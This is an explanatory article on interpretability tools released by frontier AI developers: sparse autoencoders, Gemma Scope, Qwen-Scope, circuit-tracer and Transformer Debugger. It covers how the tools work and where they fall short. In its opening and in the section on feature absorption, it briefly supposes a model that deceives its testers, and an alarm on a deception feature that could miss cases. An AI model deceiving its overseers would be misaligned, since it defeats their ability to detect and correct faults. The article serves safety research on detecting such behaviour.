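# Open interpretability tools released by frontier AI developers

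## What frontier developers have released, and the terms needed to follow it

Interpretability research explains an AI model's behaviour from its internal workings, not only from its outputs. A language model learns its rules in training, which adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the model predicts text well. Training doesn't explain how the resulting model works. Frontier developers are companies that train the most capable general AI models. Since 2023, three of them, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, have published interpretability tools alongside their papers, including software, trained components and web pages that let other people look inside a model. Much of their stated motive is alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, because a model that deceives its testers may look harmless when judged only by its outputs.

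### Activations, features and the trouble with neurons

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each one through a stack of layers. At every layer it computes a list of numbers for each token, called an activation. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, one running vector per token, called the residual stream, connects the layers. Each layer reads from this stream and adds its result to it. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) describes the stream as the bottleneck through which earlier layers communicate with all later ones. Any single layer contributes only a small part of the total, so a poor copy of one layer's output does limited damage, while a poor copy of the stream harms all the computation in later layers. Each layer has two parts that write to the stream. Attention moves information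 between tokens, and the MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on each token separately, using thousands of simple units called neurons.

The obvious way to interpret a model is to explain its neurons one at a time. OpenAI tried this in *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023), which used GPT-4 to write a short explanation of every neuron in GPT-2, an older and far smaller model, and to score how well each explanation accounted for the neuron's behaviour. Of 307,200 neurons, a little over 1,000 received an explanation that scored 0.8 or more, and OpenAI acknowledged that the vast majority scored poorly. This was partly because GPT-4's explanations were worse than those people wrote, and partly because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated concepts.

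The usual hypothesis about the cause is superposition, which *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) defines as a model representing more features than the layer has dimensions. A feature is a direction in activation space that stands for one recognisable concept or function. When there are more features than dimensions, their directions cannot all be at right angles to each other. For example, suppose an activation has two numbers and the model must keep track of three concepts. It can assign them the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which are equally spaced around a circle. All three concepts now affect the first number, so that number alone is not enough to identify which one is present. The two numbers together are enough, provided that only one concept is active at a time.

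Real activations have thousands of numbers, and the concepts may run to millions. What makes the problem look tractable is that only a small fraction of all concepts matter in any one passage, a point that OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024) uses to motivate its method. One can therefore look for a description of the activation **x** with very few active parts:

$$\mathbf{x} \approx f_1\mathbf{d}_1 + f_2\mathbf{d}_2 + \dots + f_M\mathbf{d}_M$$

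Here each **d** is a feature's direction, and each *f* is that feature's strength on the current token. *M* is much larger than the number of dimensions, and nearly all the *f*s are zero. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns the directions and computes the strengths.

Later work has weakened the case against neurons. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) makes that claim about the MLP's own units. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) reports that many features of transcoders, sparse networks that learn to reproduce an MLP's output from its input, are "neurons in disguise". But individual neurons are still hard to interpret. How much a learned dictionary of features improves on them has to be measured, and may differ between models and kinds of dictionary.

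### Why this research needs the weights

Activations arise only while a model runs. A company that sells access to its model over the internet normally returns only the finished text, not the activations. Someone who holds the weights can run the model, record any activation, change it and see how the output changes. Changing activations matters most because it tests whether they affect the output. In Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), researchers asked Claude to think of a sport silently and then name it. They found a pattern for soccer in its activations and replaced it with an equally strong pattern for rugby, and Claude named rugby. Without this replacement, the soccer pattern might have been a by-product of a decision made elsewhere in the model. Adding or removing a direction in the activations to change behaviour is called steering.

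Only Anthropic and those to whom it gives internal access can do this to Claude. Everyone else needs an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, such as Google's Gemma, Meta's Llama or Alibaba's Qwen. They need one even when a developer publishes its SAE, because an SAE is trained on activations from one place in one model and needs those activations as input. OpenAI, for example, found 16 million features in GPT-4 and put up a public viewer where visitors can browse passages that activate a feature. But visitors cannot run a new prompt through those features, steer GPT-4 with them, or check how much of GPT-4's behaviour they capture. Lieberum and colleagues said that SAEs on proprietary models were harder for the wider community to build on, and trained theirs on Gemma 2.

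### What a developer can release

At minimum, a developer can publish a paper describing its method and results, and a capable reader can often rebuild the method from it. Releasing the training code makes rebuilding unnecessary, but the reader still has to pay for the training run, which can be the larger obstacle. Training Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's first suite of SAEs, took more than 20% as much computation as training GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model of 2020. Few university groups could repeat that, even with the code.

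When a developer releases trained weights, users don't have to train the tools themselves. Google's *gemma-scope-2-4b-it*, one repository in the later Gemma Scope 2 release, holds SAEs and transcoders for a single 4-billion-parameter model, in folders organized by the part of the model they apply to. Users can load an SAE or transcoder with a few lines of Python.

Activation data is harder to share because it is so large. According to Lieberum and colleagues' figures, the activations for 8 billion tokens at one place in one layer of Gemma 2 9B fill about 100 tebibytes, and the whole project saved about 20 pebibytes. The public usually gets only an extract, which contains the passages that activate each feature most strongly and a feature label, a short description usually written by another language model. A hosted interface shows these extracts on a web page, often with a live model, so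 people can use them without writing code or supplying their own hardware. Neuronpedia, an open-source platform created by Johnny Lin, hosts most of the tools in the table below.

Researchers also need access to the model that a tool was built to study. Google publishes the weights of Gemma, so a user of Gemma Scope can download both the tools and the model. Anthropic has built its public tools on other companies' open-weight models. Gemma Scope's weights carry a permissive licence, CC-BY-4.0, while the Gemma 2 models come under Google's own terms. A file that anyone can download may still lack a general licence for reuse. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* used mostly openly licensed tools, but relied on the maker's permission for one set of cross-layer transcoders.

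### The main releases from 2023 to 2026

After the neuron explanations, OpenAI built the Transformer Debugger, which combines automatic explanations with SAEs to help a user find out why a small model chose one token over another. The next release was a full set of SAEs for GPT-2 small, which came with *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), the paper behind OpenAI's GPT-4 features. Gemma Scope followed within months with SAEs for larger and newer models.

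In 2025 the emphasis moved from single features to the connections between them. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) introduced circuit-tracer, a library that draws attribution graphs, which show how features contributed to one another and to the output for a single prompt. Its graphs for Gemma relied on transcoders from Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope. OpenAI changed the model instead of the tool. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small models in which most weights are zero, about 999 in every 1,000 in the sparsest, so that each neuron has few connections and people can follow them more easily. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) announced the work in November. A month later, Google DeepMind released its second suite, described by McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) in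 *Gemma Scope 2*, which added tools that span several layers at once. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* stressed the suite's wider coverage of chat models.

The 2026 tools produce words from a model's activations. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a natural language autoencoder (NLA), which is a pair of models. One turns an activation into text, and the other turns the text back into an activation. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, is a linear map that reads out which words an intermediate activation disposes the model to say. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe an improved version, the J++ lens. As of early December 2026, it was the newest tool released by the three companies.

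The last column of the table gives related material that the developer kept or did not include.

| Date | Developer and release | Model studied | Released | Not released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | OpenAI: neuron explanations | GPT-2 | Explanations and scores for 307,200 neurons, viewer, code | Weights of GPT-4, which wrote the explanations |
| 2024 | OpenAI: Transformer Debugger | Small models such as GPT-2 small | Tool for tracing and intervening | A version for OpenAI's large models |
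| June 2024 | OpenAI: sparse autoencoders | GPT-2 small, GPT-4 | GPT-2 small SAEs, code, feature viewer for both models | GPT-4's weights and its SAE's weights |
| August 2024 | Lieberum and colleagues at Google DeepMind: Gemma Scope | Gemma 2 2B and 9B, parts of 27B | Over 400 SAEs (over 2,000 with variants), one set of transcoders, evaluations, tutorial, demo | The saved activations; SAEs for Gemini, Google's closed model |
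| May 2025 | Anthropic: circuit-tracer | Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 1B | Library, hosted interface, example graphs | Claude's weights and the tools fitted to Claude |
| November 2025 | Gao and colleagues at OpenAI: weight-sparse models | Small models trained on Python code | The models' weights, the extracted circuits, code for viewing them | Training code |
| December 2025 | McDougall and colleagues at Google DeepMind: Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma 3, 270M to 27B | SAEs and transcoders for every layer, some multi-layer tools, tutorial, demo | Cross-layer transcoders above 1B; tools for Gemini |
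| May 2026 | Anthropic: natural language autoencoders | Claude in the research; open models in the release | Training code, trained NLAs for several open models, demo | NLAs for Claude |
| July 2026 | Anthropic: Jacobian lens | Claude in the research; open-weight models in the demo | Code, demo | Lenses for Claude |
| October 2026 | Ayonrinde and Lindsey, Anthropic Fellows Program: J++ lens | Open-weight models, with a demo on Qwen3.6-27B | Code, fitted lenses, demo | Lenses for Claude |

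The table leaves out some smaller releases. Neuronpedia's newsletter, *The Residual Stream*, lists two from Anthropic and its fellows in 2026: the Assistant Axis in January, for monitoring and stabilising a model's character, and HeadVis in June, for browsing over 36,000 attention heads in 37 models. Alibaba has published Qwen Scope, a set of SAEs for its own models. Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026) report in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* that circuit-tracer can now load transcoders from a team at Meta.

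The models in the third column have become much larger. GPT-2 small has just over 100 million parameters, while Lin and Chanin (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders*, list a hosted NLA for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3. But no row lists a release that gives outsiders both a developer's strongest model and a tool that works on it. Outsiders got a viewer for GPT-4 and a set of findings for Claude. What they learn with the tools comes from other models, so they have to argue separately that it holds for the most capable ones.

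### Three routes, and what counts as an advance

A tool release means that a developer publishes working code, trained weights or a hosted interface, not just a paper describing them. A developer can instead publish only the paper, which leaves others to rebuild the method. The other alternative is in-house work, which is interpretability research that a developer's staff do on its own models, whether or not they publish the results.

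One project can take all three routes. Anthropic introduced circuit tracing as a research method before it released the library, so for a time outsiders had only the papers. With NLAs, it published findings about Claude and a tool for open models on the same day. It had already used the method in its pre-release safety audits of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, so the findings of those audits did not result from the tool release. The in-house route is also changing. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote in December that Anthropic's interpretability team had shifted substantially towards work likely to affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, including investigations of misbehaviour by Anthropic's own models.

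The line between developers' own work and outside research is also blurred. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) has co-authors from Anthropic and Google DeepMind as well as Apollo Research, EleutherAI, MIT and Northeastern University. The two developers of circuit-tracer were Anthropic Fellows mentored by company staff. Their work on the library counts as part of Anthropic's own effort, while a university group's later use of it counts as outside research.

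A release advances outside alignment research when it helps people who don't work for the developer learn how to detect, explain or prevent unwanted behaviour in models, or improve the methods for doing so, and they would otherwise have done this later, with more effort or money, or not at all. It is hard to establish what would have happened without the release. Download figures show interest, and a paper that uses Gemma Scope shows use, but neither shows that the tool was necessary. A linear probe, a simple classifier that researchers train on activations from labelled examples, might have done the same job with much less effort. A negative result can also count, for example if outsiders use the released weights to show that a tool misleads its users. They might not have been able to test this with a paper alone.

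Some researchers would apply a stricter standard. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) describes their team's move from ambitious reverse-engineering towards directly solving problems that stand in the way of a good outcome from artificial general intelligence. By that standard, a new catalogue of features in Gemma would count for little until somebody used it to find or fix a fault. Under the looser standard, basic knowledge and better methods also count, though their value for safety may take years to appear, if it ever does.

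## Sparse autoencoders: Gemma Scope, OpenAI's releases and Qwen-Scope

An SAE turns an activation into a short list of active features, then approximately reconstructs the activation from that list. Training penalises both inaccurate reconstructions and long lists. The concepts aren't specified in advance, so the features come without names, and researchers work out what each one means by reading the passages that activate it. For example, Lieberum and colleagues describe a feature that appears to respond to idioms because it is active on "hot" in "hot cakes" and on "Croesus" in "rich like Croesus".

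### From activation to features and back

The network has two halves. The encoder multiplies the activation **x** by a matrix of weights and adds a constant to each result, which gives one score per feature. A simple rule, written σ and known as the activation function, then sets most of the scores to zero. What remains is the list of feature strengths, **f**. The decoder multiplies these by a second matrix, whose columns are the feature directions, and adds up the results to make the copy **x̂**:

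$$\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) = \sigma(\mathbf{W}_{\text{enc}}\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{W}_{\text{dec}}\,\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) + \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}$$

Early SAEs for language models used a rule called ReLU, which replaces negative scores with zero and leaves positive ones alone. Their loss, the quantity that training makes as small as possible, was

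$$\mathcal{L} = \|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\|^2 + \lambda\,(f_1 + f_2 + \dots + f_M)$$

The squared distance measures how far the copy is from the original. The sum of the strengths, known as the L1 penalty, pushes the network towards fewer and weaker features, and λ sets the penalty's weight.

To illustrate the trade-off, suppose activations have three numbers and the SAE has four features, with directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8, 0). Only the fourth feature's concept is present, at strength 2, so the activation is (1.2, 1.6, 0). If the encoder uses the same four directions as the decoder, which is how OpenAI and Google DeepMind both start training, the four scores are 1.2, 1.6, 0 and 2. ReLU keeps the three positive scores, and the decoder returns (2.4, 3.2, 0), twice the true activation.

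Training can repair this in two ways. It can leave feature 4 active alone at strength 2, or it can switch feature 4 off and use features 1 and 2 at strengths 1.2 and 1.6. Both rebuild the activation perfectly, so only the sparsity penalty distinguishes them. If each active feature adds 0.1 to the penalty, the single feature adds 0.1 and the pair adds 0.2, so training favours the single feature. The case for sparsity rests on the assumption that when several descriptions fit equally well, the model uses the shortest one, which is not guaranteed.

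The L1 penalty has a side effect. It charges for strength, not just for being active, so with λ = 0.1 the cheapest strength for feature 4 is 1.95 instead of 2. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* measured this shrinkage in trained ReLU SAEs and avoided it by dropping the penalty altogether. Its rule, TopK, keeps the *k* largest scores and sets the others to zero:

$$\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) = \text{TopK}\big(\mathbf{W}_{\text{enc}}(\mathbf{x} - \mathbf{b}_{\text{pre}})\big), \qquad \mathcal{L} = \|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\|^2$$

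With *k* = 1, the SAE keeps only the score of 2, and the decoder reconstructs the example exactly as (1.2, 1.6, 0). Researchers can also choose L0 in advance instead of adjusting λ until they get the count they want. But every token gets the same number of features, regardless of how many concepts are present. If the third concept is also present at strength 1, the activation becomes (1.2, 1.6, 1), and an SAE with *k* = 1 leaves that concept out.

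Gemma Scope uses JumpReLU, which gives each feature its own threshold θ and keeps any score above it:

$$\text{JumpReLU}_{\theta}(z_i) = \begin{cases} z_i & \text{if } z_i > \theta_i \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad\quad \mathcal{L} = \|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\|^2 + \lambda\,\|\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x})\|_0$$

The last term counts the active features regardless of their strength, so it does not shrink them. In the example, thresholds of 1.7 for features 1, 2 and 4 and 0.5 for feature 3 give the right answer both times, with one feature active in the first case and two in the second. The thresholds are hard to learn because training follows slopes, and a tiny change in a threshold usually does not change the number of active features, so there is no slope to follow. Lieberum and colleagues therefore substitute an approximate slope in a narrow band around each threshold.

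In OpenAI's comparison, its own TopK rule gave the best overall balance of sparsity and accuracy. Lieberum and colleagues at Google DeepMind preferred their company's JumpReLU, which had a small advantage in their view and lets the number of active features vary between tokens. The choice probably matters little to someone reading the features, since human raters found features from JumpReLU, TopK and a third design about equally interpretable in Gemma 2 9B.

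### How large an SAE is, and how good its copy

In Gemma 2 2B, an activation in the residual stream has 2,304 numbers, so an SAE with 16,384 features has 2,304 × 16,384, or about 37.7 million, weights in its encoder and as many in its decoder. These 75 million or so weights, plus a few tens of thousands of constants and thresholds, take up about 300 megabytes at 32-bit precision, which an ordinary laptop can hold. The widest SAEs in Gemma Scope have about a million features. An SAE of that width for the same model has 4.8 billion weights, nearly twice as many as the model has.

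A wider SAE gives a closer copy at the same L0. Raising L0 at the same width also helps, though the gain can be modest. A common measure of the error is the fraction of variance unexplained, which is 0 for a perfect copy and 1 for an SAE no better than always guessing the average activation. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) measured two of the released 16,384-feature SAEs for layer 6 of Gemma 2 2B. The unexplained variance was 22.6% for the SAE with about 38 features active per token and 18.6% for the one with about 76.

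The content of the missing part matters more than its size, so researchers also replace the original activation with the copy in the running model and measure how much worse the model predicts text. The result depends heavily on the baseline. Earlier work compared the damage with the damage from setting the activation to zero, and by that measure OpenAI's SAE for GPT-4 preserved 98.2% of performance. But zeroing the residual stream damages a model so badly that almost any copy looks good in comparison. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* proposed instead estimating how much training compute a model would need to predict text equally well. By this measure, the SAE loses much of what the model can do, since GPT-4 with the SAE inserted predicts text only as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

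Good reconstruction and low L0 are necessary, but even perfect scores on both would not show that an SAE's features mean anything. The same paper points out that an SAE with unlimited features could give every possible activation its own feature. It would reconstruct activations perfectly with one feature active at a time but explain nothing, so whether the features mean anything needs a separate test.

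### OpenAI's sparse autoencoders

OpenAI's main technical problem was that large SAEs tend to have many "dead" features. A feature that is never selected gets no correction from training, so it stays unused. Anthropic trained an SAE with 34 million features, of which only 12 million were alive at the end, and in OpenAI's own experiments up to 90% died without precautions. OpenAI initialized the encoder with the decoder's directions and added a second loss that trains dead features to reconstruct the error left by the live ones. In the 16-million-feature SAE for GPT-4, which was trained on 40 billion tokens, only 7% were dead.

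The method scaled smoothly, but larger language models needed larger SAEs to reach the same error, and OpenAI estimated that fully mapping the concepts of a frontier model might take billions or trillions of features. Many of the 16 million features it found activated with no clear pattern, or on text unrelated to their usual concept. The SAE covered only one layer, five-sixths of the way through the model, and used text in stretches of 64 tokens, which the researchers thought might be too short to show GPT-4's most interesting behaviour.

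OpenAI gave outsiders working SAEs for GPT-2 small but only the viewer for GPT-4. Neuronpedia's *Sparse Autoencoder for GPT2-Small* offers the SAEs in two widths, the larger with 131,072 features. OpenAI's repository, *Sparse autoencoders*, also contains the training script, under the MIT licence. GPT-2 small dates from 2019 and has no chat training, so it cannot refuse requests or deceive users in any interesting sense. Researchers who wanted to study these behaviours could run OpenAI's recipe on a better open-weight model, if they could pay for the training.

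### Gemma Scope

Google DeepMind paid for Gemma Scope, whose main release contains more than 400 SAEs. Lieberum and colleagues trained SAEs on all 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B and all 42 layers of Gemma 2 9B, at three sites per layer: the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream after the MLP. With two widths at each site, that comes to 156 SAEs for the smaller model and 252 for the larger, or 408 in total. A few extra widths at selected layers bring the number of features above 30 million, though many probably overlap. The full release has more than 2,000 SAEs because the team released several versions of each, with different L0 values.

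Google DeepMind said in its announcement that training the suite took about 15% of the compute used to train Gemma 2 9B, excluding one part of that model's training. An SAE is shallow and quick to train, but it has to be trained on activations from a large number of tokens, 4 to 16 billion here. Saving these activations for every site and layer took up most of the 20 pebibytes of stored activations. The team calculated that keeping them on disk for 10 to 100 days was typically at least ten times cheaper than running the model again. Storing them also let the team retrain an SAE at a new sparsity whenever they wanted.

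The coverage is uneven. The 27B model has SAEs at only three layers, and nearly all the SAEs were trained on base models, which have not yet been trained to act as chat assistants. To check whether this was a serious handicap, Lieberum and colleagues inserted SAEs into the chat version of Gemma 2 9B as it answered prompts. The SAEs trained on the base model harmed its predictions almost as little as those trained on the chat model. They reproduced the activations less accurately, and the researchers suggested that chat training adds a few new features that have little effect on the next word. If so, an average over all words would hide the features that researchers need to study refusals. Results also varied with the type and language of the text. Of the kinds of text tested, the SAEs did best on formulaic mathematics and worst on the multilingual proceedings of the European Parliament.

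Google DeepMind could not publish the text it trained the SAEs on, and it did not publish its training code. Outsiders can therefore use and test the SAEs, but they cannot repeat the training run or check how much a result depends on what was in the text. Google DeepMind released the trained SAEs but only described its training method, which is nearly the reverse of what OpenAI did.

### Features that split and features that go missing

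Wider SAEs can find more concepts, but they also often split a feature from a narrower SAE into several specialised ones, which researchers call feature splitting. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) looked for features in Gemma Scope that respond to the first letter of a word. In one SAE they found two for the letter L, one for words that begin with a capital and one for words that begin in lowercase. This split does little harm, since anyone who notices both features can add them together. Lieberum and colleagues released a series of SAEs for one layer of each of the two smaller models, with widths that double at each step from about 16,000 to 524,000, so that others could study splitting directly.

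A more troublesome fault is feature absorption, named by Chanin and colleagues. One Gemma Scope feature appears to mean "starts with S". It is active on most such words, and reading its examples one by one would give no reason to doubt that meaning. But it is inactive on "short". A feature specific to the word "short" is active instead, and its direction contains a small component of "starts with S". This feature is so strongly active on "short" that the small component supplies the first-letter information in place of the general feature. When the researchers removed that component, switching off the "short" feature no longer had a significant effect on the model's ability to name the first letter. The model was therefore using the first-letter information even though the feature that seemed to represent it was off.

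The sparsity penalty causes this. "Short" always starts with S, so an SAE that represents the word with both a "short" feature and a "starts with S" feature is penalized for two active features. If it blends the two directions into the "short" feature and leaves the "starts with S" feature off, it reconstructs the input equally well and is penalized for only one. Chanin and colleagues reproduced the effect in a toy model with four concepts whose directions were at right angles to one another. When the concepts appeared independently, an SAE with four features recovered all of them perfectly. The researchers then changed a single rule so that one concept appeared only together with another, and the SAE's feature for the broader concept switched off whenever the narrower one was present. The method failed even though the directions were at right angles and the concepts were rare, as the theory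 behind SAEs assumes.

"A is for Absorption" reports absorption in every language-model SAE tested, including hundreds of public ones, and changing the width or L0 did not eliminate it. First-letter features tended to have few false positives and many misses at low L0, and the reverse at high L0. The misses are a problem for alignment work. Suppose a researcher sets an alarm on a feature that is active when a model deceives someone. A feature for one particular form of deception may have absorbed the general one, in which case the alarm would miss that form. Studying examples where the general feature is active would not reveal these misses, because it is inactive in them.

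One remedy changes the loss. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes an SAE whose features come in a fixed order, and which has to rebuild the activation several times, using only the first few features, then a longer stretch, and so on up to the whole dictionary:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m} \|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}_{1:m}\|^2 + \text{sparsity penalty}$$

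Here **x̂**₁:ₘ is the copy made from the first *m* features. If "starts with S" comes early in the order and "short" comes late, copies made from only the early features cannot use "short". Silencing "starts with S" then makes those copies worse, so training penalizes absorption. In tests on Gemma 2 2B, this design substantially reduced absorption and splitting but did not eliminate them. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that the design takes more compute to train and does not guarantee that two training runs will find the same valuable features.

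### Gemma Scope 2

Google DeepMind used a version of the Matryoshka loss throughout its second suite. The suite covers ten models, the base and chat versions of Gemma 3 at 270 million, 1 billion, 4 billion, 12 billion and 27 billion parameters. It covers the same three sites in each layer as before. McDougall and colleagues added transcoders for every layer, mainly for tracing circuits, and two kinds of tool that span layers. A crosscoder is an SAE trained on several layers together, so it can represent a concept spread across them as a single feature. A cross-layer transcoder does the same for the MLPs' computations.

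| Tool | Layers | Features | Target L0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAEs, three sites | All | 16k, 262k | 10, 100 |
| SAEs, three sites | Four depths | 16k, 65k, 262k; also 1M in the residual stream | 10, 50, 150 |
| Transcoders | All | 16k, 262k | 10, 100 |
| Transcoders | Four depths | 16k, 65k, 262k | 10, 50, 150 |
| Crosscoders | Four depths together | 65k, 262k, 524k, 1M | 50, 150 |
| Cross-layer transcoders (270M and 1B models only) | All together | 262k, 524k | 50, 150 |

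The four depths are 25%, 50%, 65% and 85% of the way through each model. Google sometimes lists the width of 262,144 features as 256k, though it appears elsewhere as 262k.

Besides the Matryoshka loss, the team changed how it controlled sparsity. The first suite applied a fixed penalty per active feature. The second uses a penalty that grows with the square of the distance from a target L0, so the developers can choose in advance roughly how many features are active. The team also penalized features that are active too often, because they are hard to interpret. At a high setting, this penalty could eliminate every feature active on more than 10% of tokens. For the chat models, McDougall and colleagues further trained the finished base-model SAEs on Gemma's own replies to prompts from two public collections of conversations. This partly addresses the concern about chat-specific features in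 the first suite.

McDougall and colleagues also trained some of the tools several times from different random starting points, for one combination of width and L0. This lets outsiders check whether a feature they have found is a property of the model or an accident of one training run, a question that Matryoshka training doesn't settle. They also list whether Matryoshka training resolves feature splitting as an open problem.

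Open Source For You's *Google DeepMind Open Sources Gemma Scope 2* quotes the company's figures of about 110 petabytes of stored data, roughly five times as much as for the first suite, and over a trillion trained parameters. The tools have more than ten times as many parameters as the ten Gemma 3 models they describe, which total about 89 billion. The layer-spanning tools are especially resource-intensive, because a decoder that links every pair of layers grows with the square of the number of layers. This probably explains why the cross-layer transcoders stop at the 1-billion-parameter model.

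These demands come from making the tools rather than using them, so they don't support Open Source For You's conclusion that practical use will remain largely limited to well-funded laboratories and academic institutions. A 16,384-feature SAE for Gemma 3 1B has only about 38 million weights. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, by an independent researcher, used nine SAEs from the suite, at three layers and three widths. Limited resources do become a barrier for those who want all the layers of the 27B model at once, or who need an SAE that Google did not train.

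McDougall and colleagues have added a notebook that teaches how to train a JumpReLU SAE, which fills part of the gap left by the first Gemma Scope release. Lieberum and colleagues had already published Mishax, the Google tool that exposes a Gemma model's activations, with that first release. The training text remains private, apart from the chat prompts.

### Which one to use

Google DeepMind recommends the residual-stream SAEs at the four selected depths for finding features connected with a trait or behaviour, whether to steer the model or to explain what it did. For most people it suggests 262k features and a medium L0, meaning 30 to 60 active features per token. The instructions for the 4B chat model's tools suggest either 65k or 262k features. The top band of L0 starts at 90 in the announcement but at 60 in these instructions. The file supplied with each SAE gives its exact L0.

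Circuit tracing needs transcoders on all layers, and Google DeepMind recommends the versions with a skip connection, an added linear path from input to output. This path handles the part of the MLP's work that is a simple linear function, so the features don't have to. The advice may also be to use 16k features rather than 262k, because the resources needed for circuit tracing grow quickly with width on the larger models.

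The preference for a medium L0 is consistent with Chanin and colleagues' results on the first suite, where the cleanest first-letter features appeared at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the earlier layers and 50 to 100 in the later ones. They warned against treating these ranges as optimal because the best L0 varied by letter. In tests by McDougall and colleagues, wider SAEs with a higher L0 had lower reconstruction error and were not much harder to interpret, so reconstruction error doesn't support choosing a medium L0. The recommendation is best treated as a starting point, and important results are worth repeating with another width and another L0, which is easy with a suite like this.

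### Qwen-Scope

Alibaba's Qwen Team released SAEs for its own open-weight models, described in *Qwen-Scope* (2026). The release has 14 groups of SAEs for seven models, which range from 1.7 billion to 35 billion parameters. Each group has one SAE per layer, for a total of 544 by the layer counts in the report. Two of the models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Neither Gemma Scope suite covers this design. In other respects, Qwen-Scope is narrower than Gemma Scope. All its SAEs read the residual stream, and it has no transcoders. The SAEs use TopK, with *k* set to 50 or 100, and OpenAI's remedy for dead features. Only one of the seven models, Qwen3.5-27B, is a chat model.

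The Qwen Team wanted SAEs to help with building models as well as explaining them. In one case, a Qwen model answered an English prompt partly in Chinese. The team ranked the features active in the answer, found one for Chinese, and suppressed it. The reply then stayed in English, though a single example is little evidence of how often the fix works. In training, the team also added a penalty on features like this one to reduce unwanted language switching, and strengthened features linked to repetition so that the model would produce examples of endless repetition to learn from. Google's technical reports on Gemma Scope present the SAEs mainly as material for other people's research and don't report such uses.

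Outsiders can only partly check the work, because the team trained the SAEs on in-house text, as Google did. To keep training stable, the team also discarded extremely large activations, which mostly belonged to the first token of a passage, but it did not specify the cut-off, as *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* notes. Anyone who measures reconstruction error on these SAEs therefore has to guess which activations to leave out. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) responded to some of these gaps with a separate set of SAEs for the chat versions of Qwen3. These cover the attention and MLP outputs as well as the residual stream, and were trained on FineWeb-Edu, a public collection of web text.

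## Tools for tracing circuits: Transformer Debugger, circuit-tracer and weight-sparse models

An SAE shows which features are active at one place in a model, but not what activated them or what they cause further on. To find out, researchers look for a circuit, the set of components and connections that produce a particular behaviour. Transformer Debugger and circuit-tracer help people find circuits in existing models. OpenAI trained weight-sparse transformers so that their circuits would be small enough to read.

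### Transformer Debugger

OpenAI's Superalignment team, which researched ways to control AI systems more capable than people, released Transformer Debugger in March 2024. OpenAI built it to help answer questions such as why a model produced token A rather than token B, or why an attention head attended to a certain token. (Each attention layer has several heads, which move different kinds of information between tokens.) The tool lists the neurons, attention heads and SAE features that contributed most to the behavior, with a machine-written explanation of each.

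OpenAI's demonstration videos use a standard test on GPT-2 small, in which the model has to work out who receives something. After "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", for example, the right continuation is "Mary". A model gives every possible next token a score, or logit, before it turns the scores into probabilities, so the question of why it chose Mary over John comes down to one number:

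$$y = \text{logit}(\text{Mary}) - \text{logit}(\text{John})$$

Every component adds some vector **w** to the residual stream. Its direct effect on *y* is the dot product of **w** with the gradient of *y* at the end of the stream, which measures how far **w** points in the direction that increases *y*. Many components act mainly through later layers, and these can be scored by multiplying the component's activation by the slope of *y* with respect to that activation. A neuron with activation 3 and slope 0.5 gets a score of 1.5. *attention.py* uses functions for both kinds of score. To connect two components, the code described in *edge_attribution.py* differentiates the downstream component's score with respect to the residual stream, which shows how far the upstream component's vector raised or lowered that score.

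A score of 1.5 is an estimate of what the neuron contributes, because a slope measured at one point may not hold all the way down to zero. The user can check the estimate by ablating the neuron, which means switching it off and running the rest of the model to see what changes. InfoQ's *OpenAI Releases Transformer Debugger tool* quotes OpenAI's Jan Leike, who called the tool "a quick and easy way to discover circuits manually". The process is manual because the tool ranks candidates, but the user decides which ones to follow and what they mean.

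The release has four parts, according to the copy of its documentation on the software catalogue ecosyste.ms: a browser application, a server that runs the model, a small library for GPT-2 models and their autoencoders, and collections of the texts that most activate each component. All the code carries the MIT licence. The documentation of the *Activation Server* describes buttons that switch the display from MLP neurons to SAE features, and from attention heads to features of an SAE trained on attention. According to the same documentation, the tool could not score its explanations with OpenAI's 2023 method, which needed probabilities for the tokens of a prompt, because OpenAI's production models no longer supplied them. The replacement was much slower and less reliable, and it recorded an estimated activation of zero when it failed.

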